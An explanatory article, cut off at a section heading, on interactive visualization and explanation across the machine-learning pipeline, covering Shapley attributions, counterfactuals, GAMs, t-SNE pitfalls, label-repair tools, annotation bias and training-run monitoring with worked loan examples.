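# Interactive visualization and explanation of machine-learning models, from training data to deployment

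## Pipeline stages, explanations and interactive views

A machine-learning model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from example data instead of from a programmer. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default can give a learning algorithm its records of past loans, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the predictions fit those records. The language models behind today's chatbots are made in broadly the same way, but from text and with billions of parameters instead of a few dozen. The resulting models often work well, but nobody can tell from looking at a large model's parameters why it gave one answer and not another.

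Explanation and interactive visualization are overlapping responses to that problem. An explanation presents some aspect of how a model works, or why it gave an output, in terms a person can follow. An interactive visualization displays the data, the model or its results so that a person can select, filter, compare and sometimes alter them. Visual analytics combines such displays with computation, so that a person can inspect results and act on them. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) describes the aim as a partnership in which the analyst's knowledge of the subject helps to refine the model.

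### The pipeline and the people along it

Models pass through a sequence of steps called a pipeline. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) describes a nine-stage version commonly used at Microsoft, and examines how teams there worked with it, based on 14 interviews and a survey with 551 replies. A team first decides what the model is for and what type of model suits the job. It then collects data, removes faulty records, and labels each remaining record with the right answer. Next, it chooses the input features, which are the measured properties of a case that the model will receive, such as income or age. Finally, it trains the model, evaluates it on test data, deploys it, and monitors it for errors in real use. The bank in the example can label its data with little extra work because each past loan was either repaid or not, but it has labels only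 for people it chose to lend to.

The order is a simplification. According to Amershi and colleagues, a team can return from evaluation or monitoring to any earlier stage, and from training to the choice of input features. If this year's loan applicants differ from those in the training records, the team may have to collect new data and repeat the whole process. Engineers also spend much of their day on smaller loops, in which they change the model, the data or a hyperparameter (a setting fixed before training, such as how large a step the algorithm takes at each adjustment), retrain the model and check the results.

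The stages have changed for general-purpose systems such as chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists six, which overlap in practice: data collection and curation, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring with updates. Developers no longer choose input features by hand, because the model learns its own abstract features from billions or trillions of examples during pre-training. Correction now has its own stage, post-training, in which developers alternate between adjusting the model, partly through human ratings of its outputs, and testing it until it meets their specification. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so developers avoid starting over. They tend to make later fixes by fine-tuning the model further (training it more on a smaller, chosen dataset) or by changing the software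 around it, for example by adding a filter that blocks harmful outputs. A company that builds its product on another's model may have no access to the earlier stages.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people involved at different stages of the pipeline by technical skill: data scientists and engineers who build models, analysts who work with data and reports, and domain experts or decision-makers who rely on the outputs. Problems tend to start when one group hands its results to another. For example, an engineer delivers a ranked list of influential variables and believes it is a sufficient explanation. But the list does not answer the head of lending's questions: why one variable outranks another, how the prediction would change if a customer's circumstances changed, and whether the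 data can be trusted in a bad year.

Loan applicants live with the decision but see neither the model nor the dashboard. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send notices to applicants they turn down. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) mention these notices as one source of the demand for explanations.

### Explaining one refused loan

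Suppose the bank's model estimates the probability of default from two features, the applicant's debt relative to income (A) and length of credit history (B), and the bank refuses anyone with an estimate above 0.4. One applicant with high debt and a short history gets an estimate of 0.8 and is refused. To see where the 0.8 comes from, an analyst can run the model on inputs that combine this applicant's values with typical ones. For any set S of the features, v(S) is the model's estimate when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have typical values.

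| Debt (A) | Credit history (B) | Estimated probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| typical | typical | v(none) = 0.2 |
| applicant's own | typical | v(A) = 0.5 |
| typical | applicant's own | v(B) = 0.3 |
| applicant's own | applicant's own | v(A,B) = 0.8 |

**Feature attribution** gives each input feature a share of the credit or blame for the output. Measuring each feature's effect separately fails here because high debt and a short history reinforce each other. For the typical applicant, adding high debt alone raises the output by 0.3 and adding a short history alone raises it by 0.1, which explains only 0.4 of the 0.6 rise. For the actual applicant, removing only the high debt lowers the output by 0.5 and removing only the short history lowers it by 0.3, which adds up to 0.8, more than the whole rise. Each feature's share therefore depends on which one the analyst considers first.

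The Shapley value, a tool from game theory, deals with this by averaging over the possible orders. Chen and colleagues introduce it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. To pay one employee fairly, work out how much profit rises when that person joins each possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the rises. For a model, the input features are the employees and the prediction is the profit. With D the set of all features, the share of feature i is

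φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ D∖{i} of [ |S|! (|D| − |S| − 1)! / |D|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every group of features that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The second bracket is the change in the estimate when i joins the group. The first is a weight, equal to the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features both weights are ½, so

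- debt: ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.4
- history: ½ × (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2

The shares add up to 0.6, the difference between the typical applicant's 0.2 and this applicant's 0.8. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this property completeness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The 0.2 that arises only when high debt and short history occur together is split equally between them. This split was not measured in the model but follows from the fairness conditions that define the Shapley value, including the condition that features which contribute equally receive equal shares.

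Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the Shapley value to unify several existing attribution methods under the name most practitioners now know, SHAP. The model needs a value for every feature, so someone has to decide what to substitute for an "absent" one. The table above uses values from one typical applicant, but Chen and colleagues show how much the attributions can depend on that choice. In one of their examples, a linear model includes gender as a feature, and the analyst replaces absent features with zeros. A man's gender gets an attribution of zero if the data code men as 0, but −10 if the data code men as 1 and the model is adjusted to keep his prediction the same.

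Software therefore often averages over many replacement values. It can draw them from the whole dataset (the marginal approach) or only from people who resemble the applicant on the known features (the conditional approach). The conditional approach keeps the mixtures realistic but spreads credit across correlated features, so a postcode that the model never uses could receive a share because it is correlated with income.

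The other complication is the amount of computation required. Twenty features make over a million groups, and each added feature doubles the number. Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms that reduce the computation by sampling groups or by exploiting the structure of a particular type of model. LIME, another popular attribution method, instead fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one case. If that simple model is linear, its coefficients serve as the attributions.

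An attribution is also not advice, though it is easily mistaken for it. Sarpong and Commey distinguish it from a causal effect, which is what would happen if somebody intervened to change the feature. Most attribution methods compute a value relative to a reference, and their results can be interpreted causally only under assumptions that studies seldom state.

**A counterfactual explanation** comes closer to what the applicant wants to know. It gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the table, for example, typical debt with the same short credit history gives an estimate of 0.3, and the bank would have lent. A typical credit history with the same high debt gives 0.5, which is still a refusal. So although credit history accounts for a third of the rise in the attribution, fixing it alone would not get the applicant a loan. There are usually many counterfactuals,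 and some are useless to the person concerned, such as being ten years older. They also describe only the model's behavior. Paying off debt would lower the model's estimate, but it might also use up savings on which the applicant's real ability to repay depends.

**An example-based explanation** shows similar cases from the data. The loan officer might see the ten past borrowers who most resemble the applicant, seven of whom defaulted. The officer can understand this without knowing statistics, and can object that three of the ten ran restaurants during a pandemic and are weak evidence about other applicants. The cases shown depend on how the software measures similarity.

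Language models have no exact equivalent, since a user's question rarely has ten close matches with known outcomes. The closest method is tracing a behaviour back to particular training examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this among its research areas, as a way to study how harmful behaviours emerge and to choose safer training data. Unlike a similar borrower, who serves as a comparison, a traced training example is supposed to be part of the cause.

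**Models that are readable by design** need no separate explanation of this sort. Sarpong and Commey reserve the word interpretability for such cases: the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. A short decision tree qualifies. So does the generalized additive model, or GAM, which has the form

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so its expected value, E[y], is the probability of default. Each xⱼ is an input feature, and each fⱼ is a curve learned from the data that turns the feature's value into a contribution. These contributions are added to a constant, b₀. The function g, usually the logarithm of the odds, puts probabilities on a scale where adding makes sense. The bank can print one curve per feature, see that risk climbs steeply once debt passes some level, and ask a loan officer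 whether that is plausible. If it isn't, the bank can redraw the curve, which changes the model. Because the curves are the model, they describe it exactly, whereas an after-the-fact explanation of a complex model may be inaccurate.

A GAM leaves out interactions between features, and the refused loan shows how much they can matter. It adds the features' effects on the log-odds scale, which is the same as multiplying the odds (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). The typical applicant's 0.2 probability of default is odds of 0.25. High debt alone multiplies these odds by 4, and a short history alone multiplies them by about 1.7. A GAM that matched the first three rows of the table would have to multiply by both, giving odds of about 1.7 and a probability of 0.63, while the bank's original model gives 0.8. Statisticians can close such a gap by adding terms for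 selected pairs of features, but each pair needs a surface instead of a curve, and with enough of them the model becomes hard to read.

### From view to action

The usefulness of these explanations depends on what people do after seeing them. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that the tools share. The pipeline produces data, such as training records, predictions or error rates, and a view displays the data in a form people can understand. A person interprets the data using knowledge that the model lacks, then takes an action that changes part of the pipeline. The changed pipeline produces new data, and the loop repeats.

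At the bank, for example, testing might produce a list of applicants who repaid although the model predicted default. Many of them sit close together on a scatterplot. An analyst selects the group and finds nothing odd in the numbers, but a loan officer recognises seasonal workers whose recorded income covers only the winter months. The dataset contains nothing from which the model could have learned this. The team corrects the income field, retrains the model, and checks whether the group has dispersed.

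To find out what people do at the last step, Xing and colleagues coded 184 papers presenting such tools at IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference, between 2016 and 2025. Among workflows for steering a model's development, the most common actions were adjusting hyperparameters (39 workflows), modifying input features (28), selecting samples (25) and editing data (20). About 60% of the papers report a concrete action taken through the tool. In another 12.5%, users made the change outside the tool, typically in code, and 12% only describe a possible action. These figures come from the toolmakers' own descriptions and usage scenarios, so they are good evidence of what the tools make possible but weak evidence of how often they improved a model.

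Most of what a person does in such a tool doesn't change the model. Sacha, Sedlmair and colleagues (2017), in *What you see is what you can change*, distinguish interactions that only help someone explore a view from those that pass through to the model and trigger a recalculation. All the tools that Xing and colleagues examined supported exploration, with 90% letting the user select items, 66% letting the user call up details, and 59% offering filtering. An interaction has reached the model if the next applicant would get a different estimate. Relabelling forty records and retraining would probably have that effect, but filtering the display to borrowers under 25 would not. In the scheme of Sacha and colleagues, an analyst can change the model's results by editing the data, changing how the pipeline prepares it (by giving some features more weight, say), or choosing and adjusting the model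 itself.

Analysts can't always tell from the screen which sort of interaction is going on. ForceSPIRE, a system that Sacha and colleagues discuss, shows a collection of documents as a map on which similar texts lie close together. When an analyst drags two documents towards each other, the system treats them as alike, gives more weight to the terms they share, and rearranges the map. Researchers call this semantic interaction. Its appeal is that analysts don't have to think about weights, but they can also change the model when they only meant to tidy up the screen.

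Sacha and colleagues use two terms from the design theorist Donald Norman to describe what can go wrong. A gulf of execution exists when people know what they want to change but cannot find out how to change it. A gulf of evaluation exists when they cannot tell what the system has done. They may then misread the result and make a correction that worsens the model.

Language models complicate the distinction further because a user can change the output by rewording a prompt, without changing any parameters. Xing and colleagues found this pattern prominent in tools for language tasks. A company can also give its chatbot a standing instruction, which affects every later answer but leaves the underlying model the same. It therefore makes sense to use "steering" broadly, for any deliberate change to a model or its behaviour, whether through data, settings, corrections, prompts or the model's internal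 activity.

### Where the field came from

Computer programs that explain their conclusions predate most machine learning. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could report which rules had contributed to a diagnosis because people had written those rules. Models that learn from data have no such rules to report, and several research communities took different approaches to explaining them.

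Interactive machine learning began by using people to guide models. Sacha and colleagues give recommender systems as the classic example, where each film a viewer likes or dislikes is fed back into the model. In active learning, a related technique, the algorithm selects the cases for which a human label would help it most. Visual analytics grew out of research on information visualization and on how analysts reason with charts. Explainable AI made understanding models the priority. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes the launch of DARPA's Explainable AI programme as recent. DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted models that users could understand, trust and manage.

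Interactive learning and explanation have overlapping aims, but interactive learning needs the person to do something, whereas an explanation can be complete once the person has understood it. The tools partly reflect this difference. Xing and colleagues found that 15% of the papers in their survey report no action at all, a pattern they associate with explainable AI.

Surveys have divided the resulting literature in two main ways. Liu and colleagues grouped tools by whether they help users understand a model, diagnose why its training went badly, or refine it. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) grouped 259 papers by stage, with 37 on the work before model building, 78 on the work during it and 144 on the work after it. The subdivisions of the "during" stage roughly match Liu and colleagues' three purposes.

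The large "after" group consists mainly of tools that help domain experts explore a model's output without showing how the model works, which is a little misleading for readers who expect tools for checking a finished model. The division also fits language models less well than loan models, because developers keep fine-tuning language models after release. Chatzimparmpas uses overlapping categories, tagging 542 papers by whether they deal with a model's input (120), the model itself (156) or its output (363). Of those papers, 424 are aimed at practitioners and domain experts, and 113 at developers.

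## Before training: examining data, labels and input features

In the bank example, the model misjudged seasonal workers because the income field covered only their winter earnings. A mistake like this is easiest to fix before training, when the team can change records, labels and input features without retraining the model.

Simple checks come first for a table of loans. Profiler, a system in the survey by Yuan and colleagues, searches a table for anomalies, sorts them by type and recommends charts that may reveal their cause. VIVID does something similar for missing values in studies that follow the same people over time. The cause of missing values matters because, if one group stopped coming to follow-up examinations, filling their gaps with everyone else's average would hide whatever made that group different.

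Images and documents have no columns to inspect in this way. Software usually represents each one as hundreds or thousands of numbers that people can't read directly. Analysts therefore use a projection, a two-dimensional map on which similar items should lie close together.

### Mapping the data

The most familiar projection method is t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It starts in the original data and asks, for each record i, how likely i would be to pick each other record j as its neighbour if nearer records were likelier picks:

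p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers describing record i, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two records, and σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. If three other borrowers are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from borrower i, and σᵢ is 1, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each record (about 1.7 in this example, and typically between 5 and 50 in practice), and the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives each record that perplexity. It then combines the two directions to get one number per pair: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of records.

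Next, t-SNE scatters the records at random near the centre of an empty map and computes a matching probability for each pair from their map positions yᵢ and yⱼ:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

Finally it moves the points, a little at a time, to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P||Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

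Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the process to springs between all pairs of points, which pull points together if they are too far apart on the map and push them apart if they are too close. The map uses a different formula from the data because two dimensions have too little room. For example, eleven records can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but not on a flat map. The value of the map's formula falls more slowly with distance, so moderately different records can sit much further apart on the map, which opens gaps between groups.

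The divergence also tends to keep neighbours together. Each pair's term is weighted by pᵢⱼ, so errors on close neighbours dominate the sum. A pair with p = 0.1 that gets only q = 0.01 on the map adds 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the term is about −0.02. This second error is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for this pair leaves less for the others.

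The sizes of groups on the map and the gaps between them are less reliable. Because σᵢ is larger in sparse regions than in dense ones, a tight group of near-identical borrowers and a group ten times as spread out can end up about the same size. The gaps can be misleading because adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the data leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each exponential in p(j|i) gains the factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels in the fraction. With C = 100, the three borrowers at distances 1, 2 and 3 move to 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. They are now almost equally far away, but the probabilities are still 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, so t-SNE would draw the same map.

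In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) used this property to prove that even a perfectly clustered map can come from data with almost no separation between the clusters. They built such a dataset to mimic a well-known genomics dataset of 2,638 points, and its map was hard to distinguish from the real one. They also showed that t-SNE can hide real clusters. In high-dimensional data with two clusters, adding a single point at the average position destroyed the clusters on the map. t-SNE also can't draw one point much further away than all the rest, so distant outliers often end up inside a cluster. This is a serious defect for data cleaning, where the analyst is often looking for outliers.

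The impostors and the added point were constructed deliberately, and earlier proofs show that t-SNE preserves clusters that are round and well separated. But t-SNE also fails on data that was not designed to mislead it. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives many examples where t-SNE failed to show clear clusters in the data. Changing the settings did not help, because a lower divergence could go with a worse picture.

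A cluster on the map is therefore a reason to look at the original data. One check is the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a record's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means clear separation, and a score near 0 means hardly any. Some tools, such as t-viSNE, which Chatzimparmpas describes, build such checks into the display so that users can assess which regions of a projection they can trust.

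### Repairing labels

Labels can be wrong because paid annotators disagree or lack expertise, or because software that collects images from the web copies whatever descriptions came with them. In one widely used collection of clothing photographs, 38.5% of the labels were wrong. Rechecking a million photographs by hand is impractical, so label-repair tools have to select which ones a person should review.

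One way to find labelling errors is to look for labels that differ from a classifier's predictions. Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2018), in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, use a pretrained classifier to direct people to likely errors, with separate measures for three kinds of labelling error. A person checks the candidates, and the process repeats with the improved dataset. However, a classifier trained on the same faulty labels may reproduce their errors, in which case this comparison won't reveal them.

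*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) starts with a few records whose labels an expert has verified. Its algorithm looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make a model trained on the changed data predict those trusted items correctly. This is hard to compute because each candidate set of changes produces a different trained model. The method can find systematic errors as well as isolated ones. If a branch of the bank had recorded every late payment as a default, a few verified loans from that branch might be enough to find the mislabeled ones.

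DataDebugger, which Xiang, Ye and colleagues present in *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data*, combines a version of this algorithm with a t-SNE map. The tool gives each item a suspicion score

πᵢ = Dᵢ / Nᵢ

where Nᵢ is the number of its neighbours in the original data and Dᵢ the number with a different label. An item that disagrees with nine of its ten neighbours scores 0.9. Since a map of tens of thousands of images would be unreadable, the top level shows a sample that favours suspicious items, and the user can zoom in for more. Colours mark the labels. The user selects items in a region where colours mix, looks at the images, corrects the labels and adds the items to the trusted set. The algorithm then spreads the corrections through the dataset, and the user can undo a round that went wrong.

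A machine-learning expert tried it on 37,497 photographs from shopping websites, in 14 classes. The expert then repeated the exercise with the same number of trusted items per round, but this time software picked the items and the expert only verified their labels.

| Round | Trusted items so far | Correct labels, items chosen with the map | Correct labels, items chosen automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
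| Start | 0 | 61.73% | 61.73% |
| 1 | 100 | 69.14% | 68.93% |
| 2 | 189 | 71.28% | 70.11% |
| 3 | 229 | 74.21% | 71.23% |
| 4 | 306 | 75.02% | 72.44% |

Combining verified labels with the propagation algorithm accounted for 10.7 of the 13.3 points gained, and the interactive map added the other 2.6 for one expert on one dataset. The map let the expert catch a mistake by the algorithm, which had relabeled a cluster of jackets as down coats in the first round because no trusted items lay in that part of the data. The expert added 25 trusted items there and 64 in other doubtful regions, and the next round raised the share of correct labels by about two points.

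Spreading labels automatically can introduce errors. When Xiang and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in a set of 10,000 handwritten digits, the algorithm changed 875 labels, and 302 of the new ones were wrong. Overall label accuracy still rose from 90% to 94.9%. The map can also hide suspicious items. In a test that displayed 3,000 of 10,000 clothing images, only 32% of the suspicious items were recognisable as such on the map, even with the best sampling method. Most of the distortion of the classes came from t-SNE. Above 10,000 items, each round of propagation takes several minutes, which limits interactive use.

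*Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (2023) presents Reweighter, a tool that uses a smaller validation set to guide how it weights training records. People correct labels in the validation set, but for training records they confirm only which are good or bad, which is quicker than supplying exact labels. Experts reached comparable performance in 0.57 hours on average with Reweighter and 1.49 hours with DataDebugger.

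Correcting training labels usually makes a model more accurate, but not always. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in about 181,000 simulated trials in *A Simulation-Based Approach for Quantifying the Impact of Interactive Label Correction*. They corrupted between 5% and 65% of the training labels in clean sets of fashion images and news articles, then simulated an annotator who corrected some or all of the errors without making mistakes. They then trained a classifier and measured its accuracy on clean test data. Accuracy usually rose, though each further batch of corrections tended to help less than the one before. Accuracy fell in 2.6% to 6% of trials, depending on the dataset and the number of classes. These drops averaged less than one percentage point and mostly occurred when no more than 10% of the labels had been corrupted.

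Wang and colleagues found that correcting labels helps little when fewer than about 20% of them are wrong, and tests on images with real human labelling errors showed a similar pattern. They describe their results as an upper bound on the benefit. That is true with respect to how accurately the annotator corrects labels, but not which errors are corrected, because the simulation picked those at random. A tool that found the most damaging errors first could do better for the same effort. Still, a bank with 5% of its labels wrong would do well to correct a sample and retrain before paying anyone to check the rest.

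### Showing annotators what the model thinks

When most of the data has no labels yet, a team can turn to active learning, in which the model usually asks a person to label the case about which it is least certain. For two classes, a common measure of uncertainty is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability for one of them. Entropy is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.47 at p = 0.9, so the model asks about the first case. After each answer or batch of answers, the software retrains the model and chooses again.

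In ordinary active learning, the annotator sees only the case to be labelled. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) proposes also showing the model's prediction and an explanation of it, and describes an experiment to test this. Annotators judge from census data whether a person earns more than $80,000 a year. One group sees only the person's details. A second also sees the model's prediction and can correct it. The third sees the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that influenced it most. Each annotator answers 20 queries from a model that started with only two labelled records, and 20 from one already trained on 200 more.

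Explanations may help an annotator notice bad reasoning. Someone who sees that a prediction rests mostly on marital status has grounds to reject it, and could also give feedback that the reason was wrong. But explanations may also cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring is especially harmful in active learning because the model selects the cases where its predictions are least certain, and an annotator who defers to it there will confirm the errors that the labels were meant to fix. In this experiment the early model was right only 50–55% of the time before the first query, so the bar chart would often justify a prediction that was little better than a guess. The group that sees predictions without explanations is needed to tell whether any anchoring comes from the prediction itself or from the explanation.

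Suggested labels alone can greatly change how people annotate data. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw a language model's labels, either listed below the text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted as answers. Annotators adopted the suggestions often enough to significantly change the overall distribution of labels, and they felt more confident in most of the assisted conditions.

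The suggestions did not make annotators faster. On conversations from New York, annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the difference. The annotators also kept paying attention. About 12% of answers to simple comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between conditions, so such checks would not have revealed the shift in the labels.

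### Choosing and changing input features

Even when the records and labels are correct, the input features may be in a form that doesn't help the model. An analyst can select features, for instance by dropping one of two columns that carry nearly the same information. The analyst can also transform a feature, perhaps by taking the logarithm of income so that a few very rich applicants have less influence on the model. If the bank stores debt and income separately, the analyst can create a new feature by dividing debt by income.

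FeatureEnVi, another tool that Chatzimparmpas describes, supports all three. It first groups the records by the model's predicted probabilities, so the analyst can see whether a feature helps with applicants who are hard to classify or only with those the model already classifies correctly. The analyst then uses statistical measures and automatic selection methods to decide which features to keep, retrains the model and repeats the process. Domain knowledge is most valuable when a feature's statistics look best. For example, a column counting reminder letters would predict default very well, but the bank would not have that count when deciding on a loan, because it sends the letters afterwards.

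If an analyst tries fifty ratios and keeps the one with the highest validation score, that score is probably partly due to luck, and the analyst needs fresh test data to find out how much. The gain may also depend on the training settings, since FeatureEnVi does not let analysts try other ways of tuning them.

People can judge input features more easily for some kinds of data than for others. FeatureInsight, a tool for text, lets people group related words into a single feature, and most people can think of words that signal an article about baseball. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* points out that ranking the columns in a database of job candidates is much harder.

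Yuan and colleagues counted 31 papers on improving data quality but only six on improving features. Interest in improving features declined between 2016 and 2020 as neural networks learned to construct their own. The decline makes more sense for images and text than for tabular data such as loan records. Chatzimparmpas notes that methods combining many simpler models often do better than deep learning on tables whose columns are already meaningful.

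### Text collections and human preferences

A developer who prepares text for a language model has few columns to choose from but too many documents to read. The developer can have a model convert each document into a list of numbers, project the lists onto a map as points, and open documents from different regions. A dense patch might be thousands of copies of the same cookie notice, which the developer can then filter out. Xiang and colleagues suggest adapting DataDebugger to text by showing representative keywords when the user hovers over a point.

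How documents are converted to numbers determines which ones count as similar, so a map may group them by language or format when the developer cares about accuracy. Projection then adds errors. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Snoeck and colleagues that any method that reduces data to a fixed, small number of dimensions will misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

Scale is a bigger obstacle for text documents than for photographs. If one document in a million contains instructions for making a weapon, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. A map of a sample can show what is common in the collection, but finding rare material requires running a search or a classifier over every document.

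After pre-training, developers also need data about which answers people prefer. In the usual interface, an annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A common way to use these choices is to fit a score r for each answer so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If annotators split evenly between two answers, the scores come out equal. A 73–27 split puts A one point ahead.

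The interface can create such a gap on its own. Suppose annotators are evenly divided, but the screen highlights answer A as a model's suggestion and enough of them accept it to produce a 73–27 split. Training then rewards A for a preference that the suggestion produced. Schroeder and colleagues studied labels for themes, not preferences between answers, but both tasks often have several defensible answers, so a suggestion can influence which one people choose. They also found that language models' measured performance rose significantly when the models were graded against labels made with a language model's help, which can hide the problem.

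One precaution is to have annotators record their own judgement before they see the model's. Annotators followed this order for more than 10,000 items in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project that labels texts by attributes of the speaker, and an expert later reviewed the disagreements. The first judgement stays independent, and comparing it with the model's can still reveal oversights. For example, the model's output showed that annotators had missed the label "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who remarked that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

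## During training: watching a run and changing its settings

Once the data is ready, the team starts a training run. The algorithm takes a small batch of records, computes the model's predictions and measures their error with a single number, the loss. It then works out how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger. These slopes together form the gradient, and each parameter w moves a small step against its own slope g:

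w_new = w − α·g

The learning rate, α, is a hyperparameter that sets the size of each step. One step is an iteration, and one pass through all the training data is an epoch.

Training the bank's loan model might take minutes, so a team that dislikes the result can try again. If a fault occurs on the second day of pre-training a large language model and nobody notices it until the end, the run wastes nearly all of the money spent on it.

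### What a run records

Software can log almost any number that training produces. These are the most common ones, with the faults they can point to:

| Recorded signal | Usual display | Warning pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Line over iterations | Hardly falls, or swings wildly | Learning rate too low, or too high |
| Validation loss, on records kept out of training | Second line on the same chart | Rises while training loss falls | Overfitting: the model is memorising its training records |
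| Gradient size in each layer | Lines or histograms | Shrinks to almost zero, or suddenly grows | Layer has stopped learning, or the run is unstable |
| Activations, the outputs of the network's neurons | Heatmap or histogram | Zero for every input | "Dead" neurons that contribute nothing |
| Sample outputs of a generative model | Grid of images or page of texts | Samples look nearly alike | Model produces only a few kinds of output |

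Each pattern has several possible causes. A flat training loss could also come from a bug that pairs each record with another record's label. A common check is to train on only ten records. A working network can memorise ten records even if their labels are wrong, so if the loss stays high, the problem is in the code or settings, not the data.

*Visual Analytics and Human Involvement in Machine Learning* (Eisler and Meyer, 2020) describes plots for checking that a run is converging on a solution, and mentions TensorBoard, the display suite that comes with TensorFlow. Dashboards of this kind often show one average per layer, which can hide a fault in a few neurons. For example, if 999 neurons in a layer output 1 and one outputs 1,000, the average is about 2.

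### When validation loss turns upward

Suppose the bank trains a neural network on its loan records. For each loan, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the loan's actual outcome. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 84% |
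| 15 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 84% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 83% |

After epoch 10 the model keeps improving on the loans it trains on and gets worse on the others. Accuracy barely changes, because the model mostly becomes more confident in predictions that were already wrong. For example, if it gave a borrower who repaid a 60% risk of default at epoch 10 and a 95% risk at epoch 20, it was wrong both times, but the loss on that loan rose from 0.92 to 3.00. The overconfidence matters a great deal if the bank uses the probability to set interest rates, and less if it only accepts or refuses applications.

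The easiest remedy is to go back to the parameters saved at epoch 10. Software can do this automatically, a technique called early stopping. With a "patience" of five epochs, it ends the run at epoch 15 and restores the best version. If a validation loss of 0.38 isn't good enough, someone has to change the run, for example by collecting more records, using a smaller network or penalising large parameters. Before making such a change, it helps to look at the validation records. If they all come from this year and the training records come from earlier years, the model may be learning patterns that no longer hold, and a smaller network won't fix that.

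Real networks show the same contrast. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced a tool called CNNVis, compares image classifiers that differ only in the number of neurons per layer:

| Width relative to base network | Parameters | Training loss | Test loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4.22 million | 0.04 | 0.51 | 12.33% |
| 2 times | 2.11 million | 0.07 | 0.43 | 11.47% |
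| Base | 1.05 million | 0.16 | 0.40 | 11.33% |
| Half | 0.53 million | 0.34 | 0.40 | 12.61% |
| Quarter | 0.26 million | 0.65 | 0.53 | 17.39% |

The widest and narrowest networks have almost the same test loss, but their training losses show that the widest has overfitted and the narrowest is too simple to fit even its training data. But the loss curves don't show which layers to change. In the widest network, CNNVis showed an expert groups of neurons in the early layers that all detected nearly the same thing, which made those layers candidates for narrowing. In the narrowest, the last layers contained neurons that responded equally to trucks and cars.

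### Finding the fault inside the network

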